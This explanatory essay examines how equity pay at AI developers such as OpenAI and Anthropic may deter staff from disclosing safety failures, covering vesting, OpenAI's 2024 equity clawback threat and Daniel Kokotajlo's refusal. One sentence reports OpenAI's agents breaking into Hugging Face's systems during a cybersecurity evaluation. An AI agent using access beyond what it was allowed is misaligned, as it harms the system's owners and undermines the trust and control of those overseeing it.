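# Employee shares in AI companies and the willingness to disclose failures

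## How AI companies pay their staff in shares

Employees of the leading AI developers receive much of their pay as equity, meaning shares, options or similar units that give them part of the company's value. Start-ups have long paid staff this way. It saves cash while the company earns little, and it gives people a reason to stay, because equity normally becomes theirs only after months or years of work. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the sums are now large enough that they may discourage employees from disclosing failures. An employee who knows that the company released a model after a botched safety test may hold most of their wealth in its shares. If they speak up, the share price could fall or they could lose the shares. Whether this keeps people quiet depends a good deal on exactly what they hold and who controls it.

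OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026). *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, a blog post on employee ownership from NCEO, puts this at about 4.5 times what Google disclosed for 2003, the year before its listing, after adjusting for inflation. Without that adjustment, it was 34 times the average of 18 other large technology companies in the year each went public. Citing the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary, Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported £168 million of share-based pay for an average of 110 staff, or about £1.5 million each, nearly twice their wages.

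These are averages of a yearly accounting cost. A few very large grants can raise such an average, and the cost a company books for a grant is not what the employee could sell it for. The holdings staff have built up over several years are worth much more than the yearly cost. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put staff holdings at about $232 billion, or an average of $44 million per employee, with early hires holding far more.

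### Options, stock units and profit units

An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, called the exercise price. Companies usually set this price at the share's estimated value that day, so the holder profits only if the share later rises above it. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff held around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91 when the company sold shares to the public at $83. Those options were worth an average of about $80 each on paper.

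The exercise price also determines how much a fall in the share price affects an employee, so two colleagues can have quite different amounts at stake in the same piece of bad news. Suppose the share price halves from $83 to $41.50. Someone with an exercise price of $2.91 still has a gain of $38.59 per option, down from $80.09. A colleague who joined late and has an exercise price of $83 now has no reason to exercise the options, because they would be paying twice what the shares are worth.

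A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give an employee a share once they have met conditions, usually a period of service. The employee pays nothing for it. An RSU is worth as much as the share, so it becomes worthless only if the share does. Many private companies add a second condition, such as a stock market listing, and an employee who has served the required time receives no share until that condition is also met.

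For years OpenAI offered staff "profit participation units" instead of ordinary RSUs and options, according to Sherwood News. The units were modeled on the way outside investors put money into OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary in return for a share of its profits. A unit gained value when buyers expected larger profits and offered more for it, but it would be worth nothing if the profits never came. Offers from that period capped a unit's growth at ten times its starting value and barred new hires from selling for two years. Investors' returns were also capped under the old structure, with profit beyond 100 times an investor's original holding going to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

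OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* on 28 October 2025 that the company had completed a recapitalization, a rearrangement of its ownership. According to Transformer, employees and investors now hold regular equity, with no cap on how much its value can rise.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that offered its shares to the public, describes a "Class E" share for employees other than the founders. The share carries votes on a few limited matters and no economic rights, so an employee who lost one would lose those votes but no money.

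### One grant, from award to free sale

Vesting is the schedule by which granted equity becomes the employee's own. Owning a share and being able to sell it are separate things, however, and at any moment a piece of equity is in one of four states:

- **Unvested.** The employee has a promise, which normally lapses if they leave for any reason.
- **Vested but unsellable.** The equity belongs to the employee, who has no permitted way to turn it into cash.
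- **Vested and sellable only when the company permits.** A sale is possible, on a date and on terms that the company sets or approves.
- **Freely sellable.** The employee can sell on a public market on any trading day.

Equity in the middle two states is illiquid, to use the financial term.

In this hypothetical example, an engineer named Dana joins a private AI company and receives 48,000 RSUs that vest over four years. Her RSUs have only the service condition, and the calculations exclude tax. The table shows how many of her units are in each state at each event.

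| Event | Unvested | Vested but unsellable | Sellable only when the company permits | Freely sellable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award (month 0) | 48,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff (month 12) | 36,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Just before resignation (month 30) | 18,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Just after resignation | 0 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Tender offer opens (month 36) | 0 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Listing (month 45) | 0 | 21,600 | 0 | 2,400 |
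| Lock-up ends (month 51) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21,600 |

**Award.** The offer letter values Dana's grant at $2.4 million, based on the company's own valuation of $50 a share. She owns none of it yet. The company chose the number of units and the schedule, and in most of the United States it can dismiss her for almost any reason, which would end the grant.

**Cliff.** A cliff is the minimum time an employee must stay before any equity vests. Dana's cliff is the usual twelve months, after which the first 25% of a grant vests (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). If the company dismisses her in month 11, she leaves with no shares. A month later, she would have 12,000 shares, worth $720,000 if the price has reached $60.

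AI developers have been shortening this wait. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish it, and Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar change in summer 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Walker attributes OpenAI's decision to competition for scarce engineers. Staff heard a different reason, according to Nusca (2025), whose *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* quotes a report that the company wanted new employees to "take risks without fear of being let go" before their first equity arrived. Those risks were presumably technical and commercial, but the explanation assumes that people waiting for a large sum to vest behave more cautiously, which would also apply to a new hire with an awkward safety finding.

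**Monthly vesting.** After the cliff, another 1,000 units vest each month. By month 30 the company values each share at $80, so Dana has $2.4 million in vested shares and $1.44 million unvested, and each further month of work vests another $80,000. The number of units she could lose if dismissed falls from all 48,000 in month 11 to 1,000 in month 47. In practice, employees rarely run out of unvested shares, because many technology companies give them further grants, each with its own schedule.

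Vesting can also create a tax bill. Wilson (2026) points out in *AI liquidity* that staff of private companies may owe tax on their equity before they can sell any of it to pay. At this stage Dana may be short of cash despite being rich by the company's valuation.

Dana resigns in month 30. Her 18,000 unvested units lapse, as she knew they would. She keeps her 30,000 vested shares unless the company has reserved the right to cancel them or take them back. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened this kind of clawback in its exit papers. A clawback takes away pay for work an employee has already finished, whereas under ordinary vesting rules she loses only pay for work she has not yet done.

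If Dana had held options instead, she would have had a limited time to exercise them after resigning. Many companies give employees who leave about 90 days before their vested options expire. She would have had to pay the exercise price, and possibly tax on the gain, for shares she could not yet sell.

**Tender offer.** Six months after Dana leaves, the company arranges a tender offer, an organized sale in which a private company or its investors buy shares from staff. The price is $100 a share, and each participant may sell up to 20% of their vested shares. Dana sells 6,000 for $600,000. The company chose almost every term, including the date, the limit per person and whether former employees could take part. If it had excluded them, Dana would still have owned 30,000 shares but had no buyer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run such sales for current and former staff. A share broker quoted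 by Wilson calls them "just a release valve for liquidity". The company controls these sales, and they remain the main way for OpenAI's staff to turn shares into cash, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026.

**Listing.** In month 45 the company sells shares to the public at $120. Dana's remaining 24,000 shares are worth $2.88 million at that price, and she can now look up the share price every day, but a lock-up stops her from selling most of them. A lock-up is a period after a listing during which insiders and staff may not sell some or all of their shares. The company and the banks that run the listing agree on its length and exceptions. Dana's lasts six months and exempts 10% of her holding. She sells those 2,400 shares on the first day for $288,000.

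Lock-ups often end in stages. Anthropic's staff, former staff and directors, other than founders, could sell up to 10% of the group's restricted holdings from the first trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Other restricted shares could become eligible for sale 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date, under further caps and conditions. According to Fore, another 35% of non-founder employees' stock becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

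A lock-up leaves employees exposed to changes in the share price, with little they can do in response. Anthropic's shares fell by about a fifth while most staff shares were still locked. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The same article warns that the price may drift lower as more shares are unlocked, so employees waiting to sell have to worry about their colleagues' sales as well as the company's results.

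**End of the lock-up.** By month 51 the invented company's share price has fallen to $90. Dana's last 21,600 shares are worth $1.94 million, about $650,000 less than on the day of the listing, and she can sell them at any time. The company no longer has any control over them, so she can lose money on them only if the share price falls.

A current employee would have less freedom to sell shares. Listed companies commonly let staff sell only during certain weeks of the year, and US law forbids trading on important information that the public does not have. An engineer who has discovered a serious hidden failure therefore cannot lawfully sell shares before the failure is disclosed, even if those shares are otherwise freely sellable.

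### Promises of silence and kinds of speech

Along with the equity papers, employees sign agreements that limit what they may say. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. Nearly every technology company asks for one at hiring, mainly to protect product plans, code and customer data. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticize the company, even with public or true information. Companies more often ask for one when an employee leaves, in return for severance pay.

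A former employee can break a non-disparagement agreement without breaching confidentiality, and the reverse is also possible. If Dana writes that her old employer treats safety as an afterthought, and cites only newspaper reports, she disparages the company without revealing confidential information. Telling a friend at a rival firm about an impressive unreleased model would breach confidentiality but wouldn't disparage anyone. A company that drops its non-disparagement terms therefore frees former staff to give their opinion of it, but can still bar them from disclosing the test results and internal messages that might support that opinion.

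There are also several ways to speak about a company's failures, and equity affects each differently. Suppose Dana learns in month 20 that the company released a model that had failed one of the company's own safety tests. She might raise a concern, meaning she tells her manager or the board. This breaks neither agreement, and it has no immediate effect on the share price if the matter stays inside the company. She does risk retaliation, which is punishment for the report through dismissal, demotion or loss of money. If she were dismissed in month 20, she would lose the 28,000 units that have not vested.

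She might instead publicize the failure by giving the test results to a newspaper, which puts far more at stake. The results are confidential and the story reflects badly on the company, so she may breach both her confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. The news may also lower the value of the 20,000 shares she already owns and of her colleagues' shares. Resigning first does not protect her if the company has kept the right to claw back her shares or can exclude her from tender offers.

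Or she might sign an open letter arguing that AI companies in general are moving too fast. She would reveal no secret by signing and, if the letter names no company, would probably disparage none. But the public would not learn about the failed test. When former employees warn about AI in interviews and essays, they show that general warnings are possible at a company, but this is weak evidence that anyone there feels free to publicize a particular failure.

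## How OpenAI tied vested equity to silence, and how the policy ended

In May 2024 two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, posted a friendly farewell. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and added several days later that he thought the company had moved away from a safety-focused culture. Former colleagues who might have explained why they left kept quiet. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported a reason for their silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). She had seen OpenAI's agreement for departing staff, which required those who signed it not to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity.

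OpenAI did not answer Piper's questions in time for publication. A spokesperson later told her that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, the chief executive, went further on 18 May by acknowledging on social media that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity. He apologized for it and said the company was already rewriting the papers. Four days later, a second article by Piper in the news site Vox drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and published several of them. Readers can trace the threat through these documents, from the contract that governed staff equity to the emails that pressed people to sign.

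### From a grant of units to a promise of silence

OpenAI's staff held their profit participation units through a company called Aestas, LLC and a related management company. The 10 April version of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rights of everyone who held units in Aestas. Much of it is ordinary, including a four-year vesting schedule like Dana's.

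The unusual term, on page 51, gave departing members 60 days to sign a general release, which lawyers commonly understand as a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far. If they did not sign, all their units, including vested ones, fell to zero as of the day they left, and they had to return any payments received on those units since then.

OpenAI had kept the right to decide what the release would contain, requiring it to be in "form and substance acceptable to the Company". The company accepted a few limits on that right. For instance, the release could not take away a member's claims over things that happened after they left. None of the limits ruled out a promise of silence, but a new recruit might have thought little of the release, since employers commonly want a promise not to sue.

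OpenAI (2024) repeated the requirement in its letter to people who resigned, which said they had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. Someone who missed that deadline still had more than seven weeks to satisfy the Aestas contract, but they would have needed a fresh release from the company, because only a text that the company accepted would count.

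The seven days gave people little time to absorb the agreement. Paragraph 14 contained the non-disparagement promise, in which the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date and also covered the company's officers, directors, employees and investors. A critic might have argued that a sober account of a failed safety test was not "calculated to harm" anyone, but a private arbitrator would have decided the point after the critic had spoken, with the critic's equity at stake.

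Under Paragraph 10, employees promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", with exceptions for their lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, and for disclosures that the law required or protected. If one of these people told anyone else, the employee was liable. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. At the least, a former employee could not tell a journalist that they were declining to comment because their shares depended on their silence.

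The release also contained the promise not to sue, which was broad. The claims employees gave up included those for retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed. An engineer whose manager had punished her for a safety report would therefore have given up her right to sue over that punishment. She could still give information to a government agency, but she waived any money she might have won from OpenAI as a result.

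In return, paragraph 1 offered employees only the right to keep units that had already vested. Under paragraph 11, OpenAI could recover that equity, along with its legal fees, if it later established a breach. An employee who signed in 2022 and gave a critical interview in 2024 would therefore have risked the same units as one who had refused to sign.

The Aestas contract also let OpenAI cancel vested equity without anyone having refused to sign a release. The company could remove a member if it determined in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and could then cancel their units at its sole discretion. Because the contract required a ground for removal, this power was somewhat narrower than Vox's summary, which said OpenAI could wipe out the vested equity of any employee it dismissed. But a company could try to argue that an employee who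 had given damaging test results to a newspaper was harming its interests.

### How OpenAI pressed people to sign

OpenAI's staff used the threat to equity in correspondence with departing employees. When one asked for another week to review the papers in the spring of 2024, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days", according to Vox. When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

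Piper asked four experts in employment and labor law whether that was true. She quoted one, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Piper wrote that most former employees gave in, but she did not say how many.

At least one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. The company then sent him new papers with a different threat. If he did not sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, which would have left him with units he could not sell. Vox could not establish who had authorized this. OpenAI's spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

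The change of tactic suggests that someone at OpenAI doubted whether the original threat would hold up under a lawyer's review. It also shows how easily the company could switch to another means of pressure.

### Who signed, and who knew

Altman wrote in his apology of 18 May, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message obtained by Vox that the provision had existed since 2019, and added, "The team did catch this ~month ago." He took the blame for the delay.

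The leaked papers carry the names of four senior people. Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, then head of personnel, signed the exit letter that included the sentence about signing to keep vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, is named on the release. Altman signed the Aestas contract of 10 April 2023 three times on one page, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members, under a power to act for them.

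These signatures prove different things. Kwon's account is the hardest to reconcile with the documents. The sentence in the 2024 exit letter is short and plain, and it appears above his name. He may have approved a template years earlier and not looked at it again, but as the company's chief lawyer he could hardly have misunderstood the sentence if he read it.

It is less clear how much Altman knew. He signed a long, technical contract, and chief executives often sign such contracts on their lawyers' advice without reading every page. If he read the clause on page 51, he would have learned that people who refused to sign a release would lose their vested units, but not that the release contained a lifelong ban on criticism, because the Aestas contract mentions only a release of claims. His signature therefore shows that he approved the power to cancel equity, but not whether he knew what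 his staff were using it to obtain. Gizmodo went further, concluding that the documents suggest he did know. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the contract without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not answer the question.

In April 2025, Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to its competitor Anthropic, gave a declaration to the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees about his knowledge of the company's practices and his part in them, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had some basis for his view because he had worked at OpenAI, but he was working for a rival when he gave the declaration. The published documents do not settle whether his accusation is correct.

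Kwon's figure of about a month puts the discovery in roughly April 2024, the month Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, forecasting AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more of its effort guarding against the risks of its models. Kokotajlo later said that Altman seemed to agree but that little changed. In April 2024 he resigned and told his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald.

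On the forum LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that donors should reward Kokotajlo. In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo explained that he wanted to keep his ability to criticize the company in future. He had nothing in particular to disclose yet, wasn't sure what he would want to say, and was "a bit scared of media attention". He also pointed out that he was not completely free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined. Refusing the exit papers had only kept him from taking on new ones.

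The equity he thought he was giving up came to about 85% of his family's net worth. Another user asked whether he meant that the family had been worth $100 and lost $85, or that it was worth $15 after giving up $85. He answered "The latter", which shows that he already regarded the money as gone. On either reading, the units were worth more than five times everything else the family owned.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. TIME put it at about $2 million. He had said that it was unclear how to value the units, which no one could sell on an open market, so it is unsurprising that the two figures differ. If $1.7 million was 85% of the family's wealth, they had about $300,000 in other assets.

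Kokotajlo kept his equity. Piper's first article reported that he had to surrender it, as he believed when he left. In May 2024, after the company reversed itself, he confirmed that he had his vested units. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later wrote a forecast of AI progress with him, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that Kokotajlo had "attempted to sacrifice" millions of dollars and that OpenAI had not been prepared for a refusal.

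Kokotajlo got the money back, but when he refused to sign, he expected to lose most of what his family had. His case shows that a person can turn down such an agreement even when they expect to lose that much. It is poor evidence of how often people do, because he is well known for refusing in public, while those who signed had promised not to discuss the agreement.

Forum users looked for ways to help the next person who refused to sign lose less money. simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work give Kokotajlo some money or social reward, to encourage others to refuse too, but thought that repaying his whole loss might be too much. A second user offered to try to raise a substantial part of it. A third thought the money would do more good in a lawsuit. If a court ruled that OpenAI could not take vested equity from people who declined to sign, every former employee would benefit.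 OpenAI dropped the policy before anyone tried either idea.

### The release of May 2024

On 22 May OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and would release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The company said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now.

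On 23 May, OpenAI sent former employees a memo acknowledging that they might have heard they had to sign a general release, including a non-disparagement provision, to keep their vested units. The company wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. This covered people who had refused, like Kokotajlo, as well as the larger group who had signed. The company also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or the non-solicitation terms, under which people had agreed not to recruit its staff.

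Under the exception for mutual agreements, if OpenAI and a departing employee had promised not to criticize each other, both remained bound. Such terms are usually negotiated, so the people who still had to keep silent may have included some of the more senior former employees, who would have had the most to tell. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not say how many mutual agreements it had.

It eventually became reasonably clear that OpenAI had sent the release memo widely, but outsiders could not easily check this at first. Few recipients said publicly that they had received it, and some observers suspected that OpenAI had written only to some of its former staff. Anyone left out would still have been bound by the old promise of secrecy and could not safely have complained.

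OpenAI's release of former employees did not lift their duty of confidentiality, which matters more for the disclosure of failures than the obligations it did lift. Employees had all accepted this duty on joining, and those who signed the exit papers had accepted it again in sweeping terms. In paragraph 12 of the exit papers, OpenAI counted as proprietary its "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies", along with trade secrets and computer code. Former employees who published a safety procedure that the company had skipped could still expect a legal claim. Kokotajlo and others addressed this gap in their open letter of June 2024.

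The company could also still decide who could sell. Vox called the new commitments "a huge step forward" but asked OpenAI to promise that it would also never exclude people from a sale of units for criticizing it or declining to sign something. The statement of 22 May did not include that promise. A memo also could not by itself delete a clause from the Aestas contract, although it would have made the clause much harder to use. The clause applied to the old profit units, and staff have held regular equity since OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025.

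### Why a threat can work if no one carries it out

OpenAI threatened to cancel vested equity in both its contract and its letter, and the emails show that it used the threat to get signatures. But no confirmed case has emerged of OpenAI canceling a former employee's vested units. The company has consistently denied doing so, Vox found no example in the leaked papers, and the best-known person to refuse to sign kept his units.

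OpenAI's leaders offered this record as reassurance, but a company has to carry out such a threat only against people who defy it. If nearly everyone signs, there will be almost no cancellations, whether or not the company was bluffing. A threat is also cheaper than severance, which the company has to pay to each person who agrees to stay silent.

A leaver in Kokotajlo's position would have had $2 million in total, $1.7 million of it in units. If she thought there was only a one in ten chance that the company would cancel them, her expected loss from refusing would be $170,000. But most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a risk of near ruin. Economists often model this by assuming that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally, however rich they are. On that assumption, she would give up as much as $346,000, about 17% of her wealth, to remove the risk. Someone with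 only a tenth of their wealth in units would give up about 1% of it to avoid the same one in ten chance, barely more than the expected loss. A doubtful threat is thus much more frightening to people whose wealth is mostly in one company, as it often is for staff at AI developers.

She would be weighing this against the right to criticize the company at some point in the future. That right may seem to be worth very little when the papers arrive, because most people who leave a company have no scandal to reveal. If she did later find something to say, she would take all of the risk, while most of the benefit would go to the public.

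The secrecy clause made it harder for leavers to tell whether the threat to cancel their units was a bluff. A leaver who knew that five colleagues had refused to sign and kept their units would have put the chance of cancellation far below one in ten. But those who had signed could not lawfully tell her what they had agreed to, and the seven-day deadline left little time to find the few who had not. This may be why one public refusal, followed by one news story, did so much damage to the policy. Within a week, the company had disowned a power it had held since 2019.

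Taking $1.7 million from a safety researcher for refusing to keep quiet would certainly have brought OpenAI a lawsuit and terrible publicity, and a departing employee with a good lawyer might have realized that the company would hesitate to do it. The man who received the second set of papers seems to have realized this. But he needed money for a lawyer and the nerve to wait, and OpenAI could still make another threat.

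Nobody knows how much criticism the threat prevented. Leike published his on the day of Piper's first article, before OpenAI had released anyone from the agreements. He wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", according to the NZ Herald story. Others may have had nothing to add, or stayed quiet out of loyalty or concern for their careers. The period after the memo doesn't offer a clean comparison either, because the duty of confidentiality remained.

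## The view that a large stake in the company discourages candor

In 2024, OpenAI gave up its threat to cancel vested equity, but its staff still have much of their wealth in the company. Some critics think this is enough to keep people quiet. An employee who publicizes a failure may lower the company's value and so make herself poorer, even if nobody at the company punishes her.

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, raised this concern in 2024 with Holden Karnofsky, an AI policy researcher married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Commenting on Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he was trying to turn the equity into cash. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all of it. Scholl has also argued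 that AI companies should pay cash to the people who judge whether a model is safe to release, because those people now stand to lose huge sums if they raise the alarm.

Some people who accept Anthropic's equity share the worry. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of the company's Claude models, and acknowledged a risk of "distorting incentives" from his equity. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left the company or its shares fell. When Scholl pressed him, Carlsmith agreed that choosing safety over commercial success can cost staff a lot of money. He still decided to take the equity for now, partly to give money away and partly for his family and his own freedom.

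### The argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Much of an employee's wealth depends on the company's value.
2. The company's value depends partly on its reputation.
3. Disclosing a failure harms that reputation.
4. People avoid harming their own wealth.

If all of this is true, employees with large stakes will disclose fewer failures than they would if the company paid them the same amount in cash. Some may still speak, so a few outspoken former employees do not refute the argument.

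Staff wealth depends on company value. Cameron cites estimates that nearly all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees were millionaires on paper once the company listed, and that up to 2,800 of them had holdings above $10 million. These fortunes can change quickly. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, so a stake that kept pace would have more than doubled in three months. Employees who have sold shares in tender offers, or who were already wealthy, depend less on the next valuation.

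Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or abandon purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst said that safety problems can hurt investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Because safety is central to Anthropic's brand, a failure might hurt it more than the same failure would hurt a competitor.

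However, companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate". The warnings show that Anthropic's lawyers thought reputational damage was possible, but don't quantify it. A company can also lose customers by being cautious. The Pentagon dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

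### Whether news of a failure lowers the valuation

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that news of a safety failure lowers an AI company's value by an amount its staff would notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) drew on 1,901 AI incidents and found that, for half of those the researchers could match to a company's filings, the company had told investors about that type of risk. The other half may have cost the companies nothing, or may have created financial risks that investors should have heard about. The researchers leave this question to future work that would link incidents to fines, lawsuits and share returns.

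*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found that shares fell by an average of 21% after AI incidents, beyond what the wider market would explain. The sample was only five American financial firms, so one or two disasters could produce that average. The firms are also a poor guide to AI developers because they were users of AI and their business depends on the trust of depositors and clients.

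*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether shares more exposed to news about AI risk earn different returns. They did for at least one type of risk, but not for all types. Because the study covers the whole stock market, an engineer can't use it to predict how her employer's shares will move the day after a newspaper publishes her test results.

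Cyberattacks are a closer comparison because they are also technical failures that embarrass a company. Research on listed companies has found that share prices fall by about 0.9% on average after news of an attack, again after allowing for the wider market. Falls tend to be larger when influential news outlets carry the story, and an employee with evidence of a serious failure would probably take it to one of those. A fall of 1% or 2% after an ordinary safety story is therefore plausible. By comparison, Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% when its revenue grew by a disappointing 45% in three months.

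OpenAI's recent history shows how easily other news can outweigh such an effect. At the start of June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was last valued at $852 billion. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By October OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company later lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put the money raised by early November at $11 billion.

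An employee who held shares throughout would have seen OpenAI's valuation rise by almost half, despite one of the most widely reported safety failures in the industry's history. The valuation might have risen further without the break-in. The company's revenue was approaching $70 billion, and growth on that scale could hide a loss of several percent. Some investors may have taken the incident as evidence of how capable the agents were.

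General warnings do not seem to have frightened investors much either. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post about the danger of human extinction that drew more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ten weeks later, the company raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing. But Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so investors did not learn of any specific failure from him.

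The argument can still hold despite some of this evidence, because an employee acts on the fall in share price that she expects. If she believes that disclosure will cut the price by 10%, she may stay quiet even if the actual drop would have been 1%. She may also have found something much worse than the incidents that investors have ignored. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and evidence that one was likely could presumably destroy much of a company's value.

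### What disclosure might cost one employee

People sometimes act against their own financial interest. William Saunders, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TIME that giving an interview might cost him access to vested equity worth millions of dollars. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI once required all its staff to sign a commitment to put the company's charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", though such a promise is easy to make on the day someone joins. Finding out whether share pay makes people less likely to report wrongdoing requires studies of many employees, which researchers have so far carried out mainly at other kinds of companies.

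An example with invented numbers shows which losses would matter most. Suppose an engineer holds $3 million in vested equity and $2 million in unvested equity. She is considering giving a newspaper proof that her employer hid a failed safety test. She expects the story to lower the company's value by 2%. She also sees a 30% chance that the company will dismiss her and a 5% chance that it will find a way to cancel her vested equity.

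| What might happen | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's value falls by 2% | Certain | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The company dismisses her | 30% | $2 million | $600,000 |
| The company cancels her vested equity | 5% | $3 million | $150,000 |

The expected costs add up to $850,000, or 17% of her equity. This total is slightly too high, because she can't lose money on a falling share price if she has already lost the shares. If the three events are independent, the exact figure is $835,000. Neither figure includes her salary or any legal bills.

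The fall in the value of her shares makes up less than an eighth of the total. The shares would have to fall by 12%, or $600,000 on her $5 million stake, to cost her as much as the risk of dismissal. Anthropic's shares fell by about that much on 24 November 2026, and the cause was not immediately clear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Staff at a listed AI company may face swings of this size whether or not anyone discloses anything.

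If the chance of dismissal were only 5%, its expected cost would be $100,000, the same as the loss from the 2% fall in the share price. For an engineer with $4.8 million vested and only $200,000 unvested, even a 30% chance of dismissal would have an expected cost of $60,000, less than she would lose from the fall in the share price. The view that a large stake alone keeps people quiet is therefore most convincing for long-serving staff with few unvested shares, at a company that seldom dismisses people for speaking up.

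A new employer could remove much of the cost of dismissal. If another company gave the engineer $1.5 million in equity to replace the $2 million she lost, dismissal would cost her $500,000. A 30% chance of it would then cost $150,000, the same as a 3% fall in her old employer's value. With a full replacement, dismissal would cost her no equity, and the remaining $250,000 would come from the falling share price and the risk of cancellation.

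Competitors do make such offers. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes how the heads of Microsoft and Salesforce courted OpenAI's staff when the company was in turmoil. But employers might be warier of an engineer who, unlike those staff, had given confidential documents to a newspaper. Her new grant could also take years to vest.

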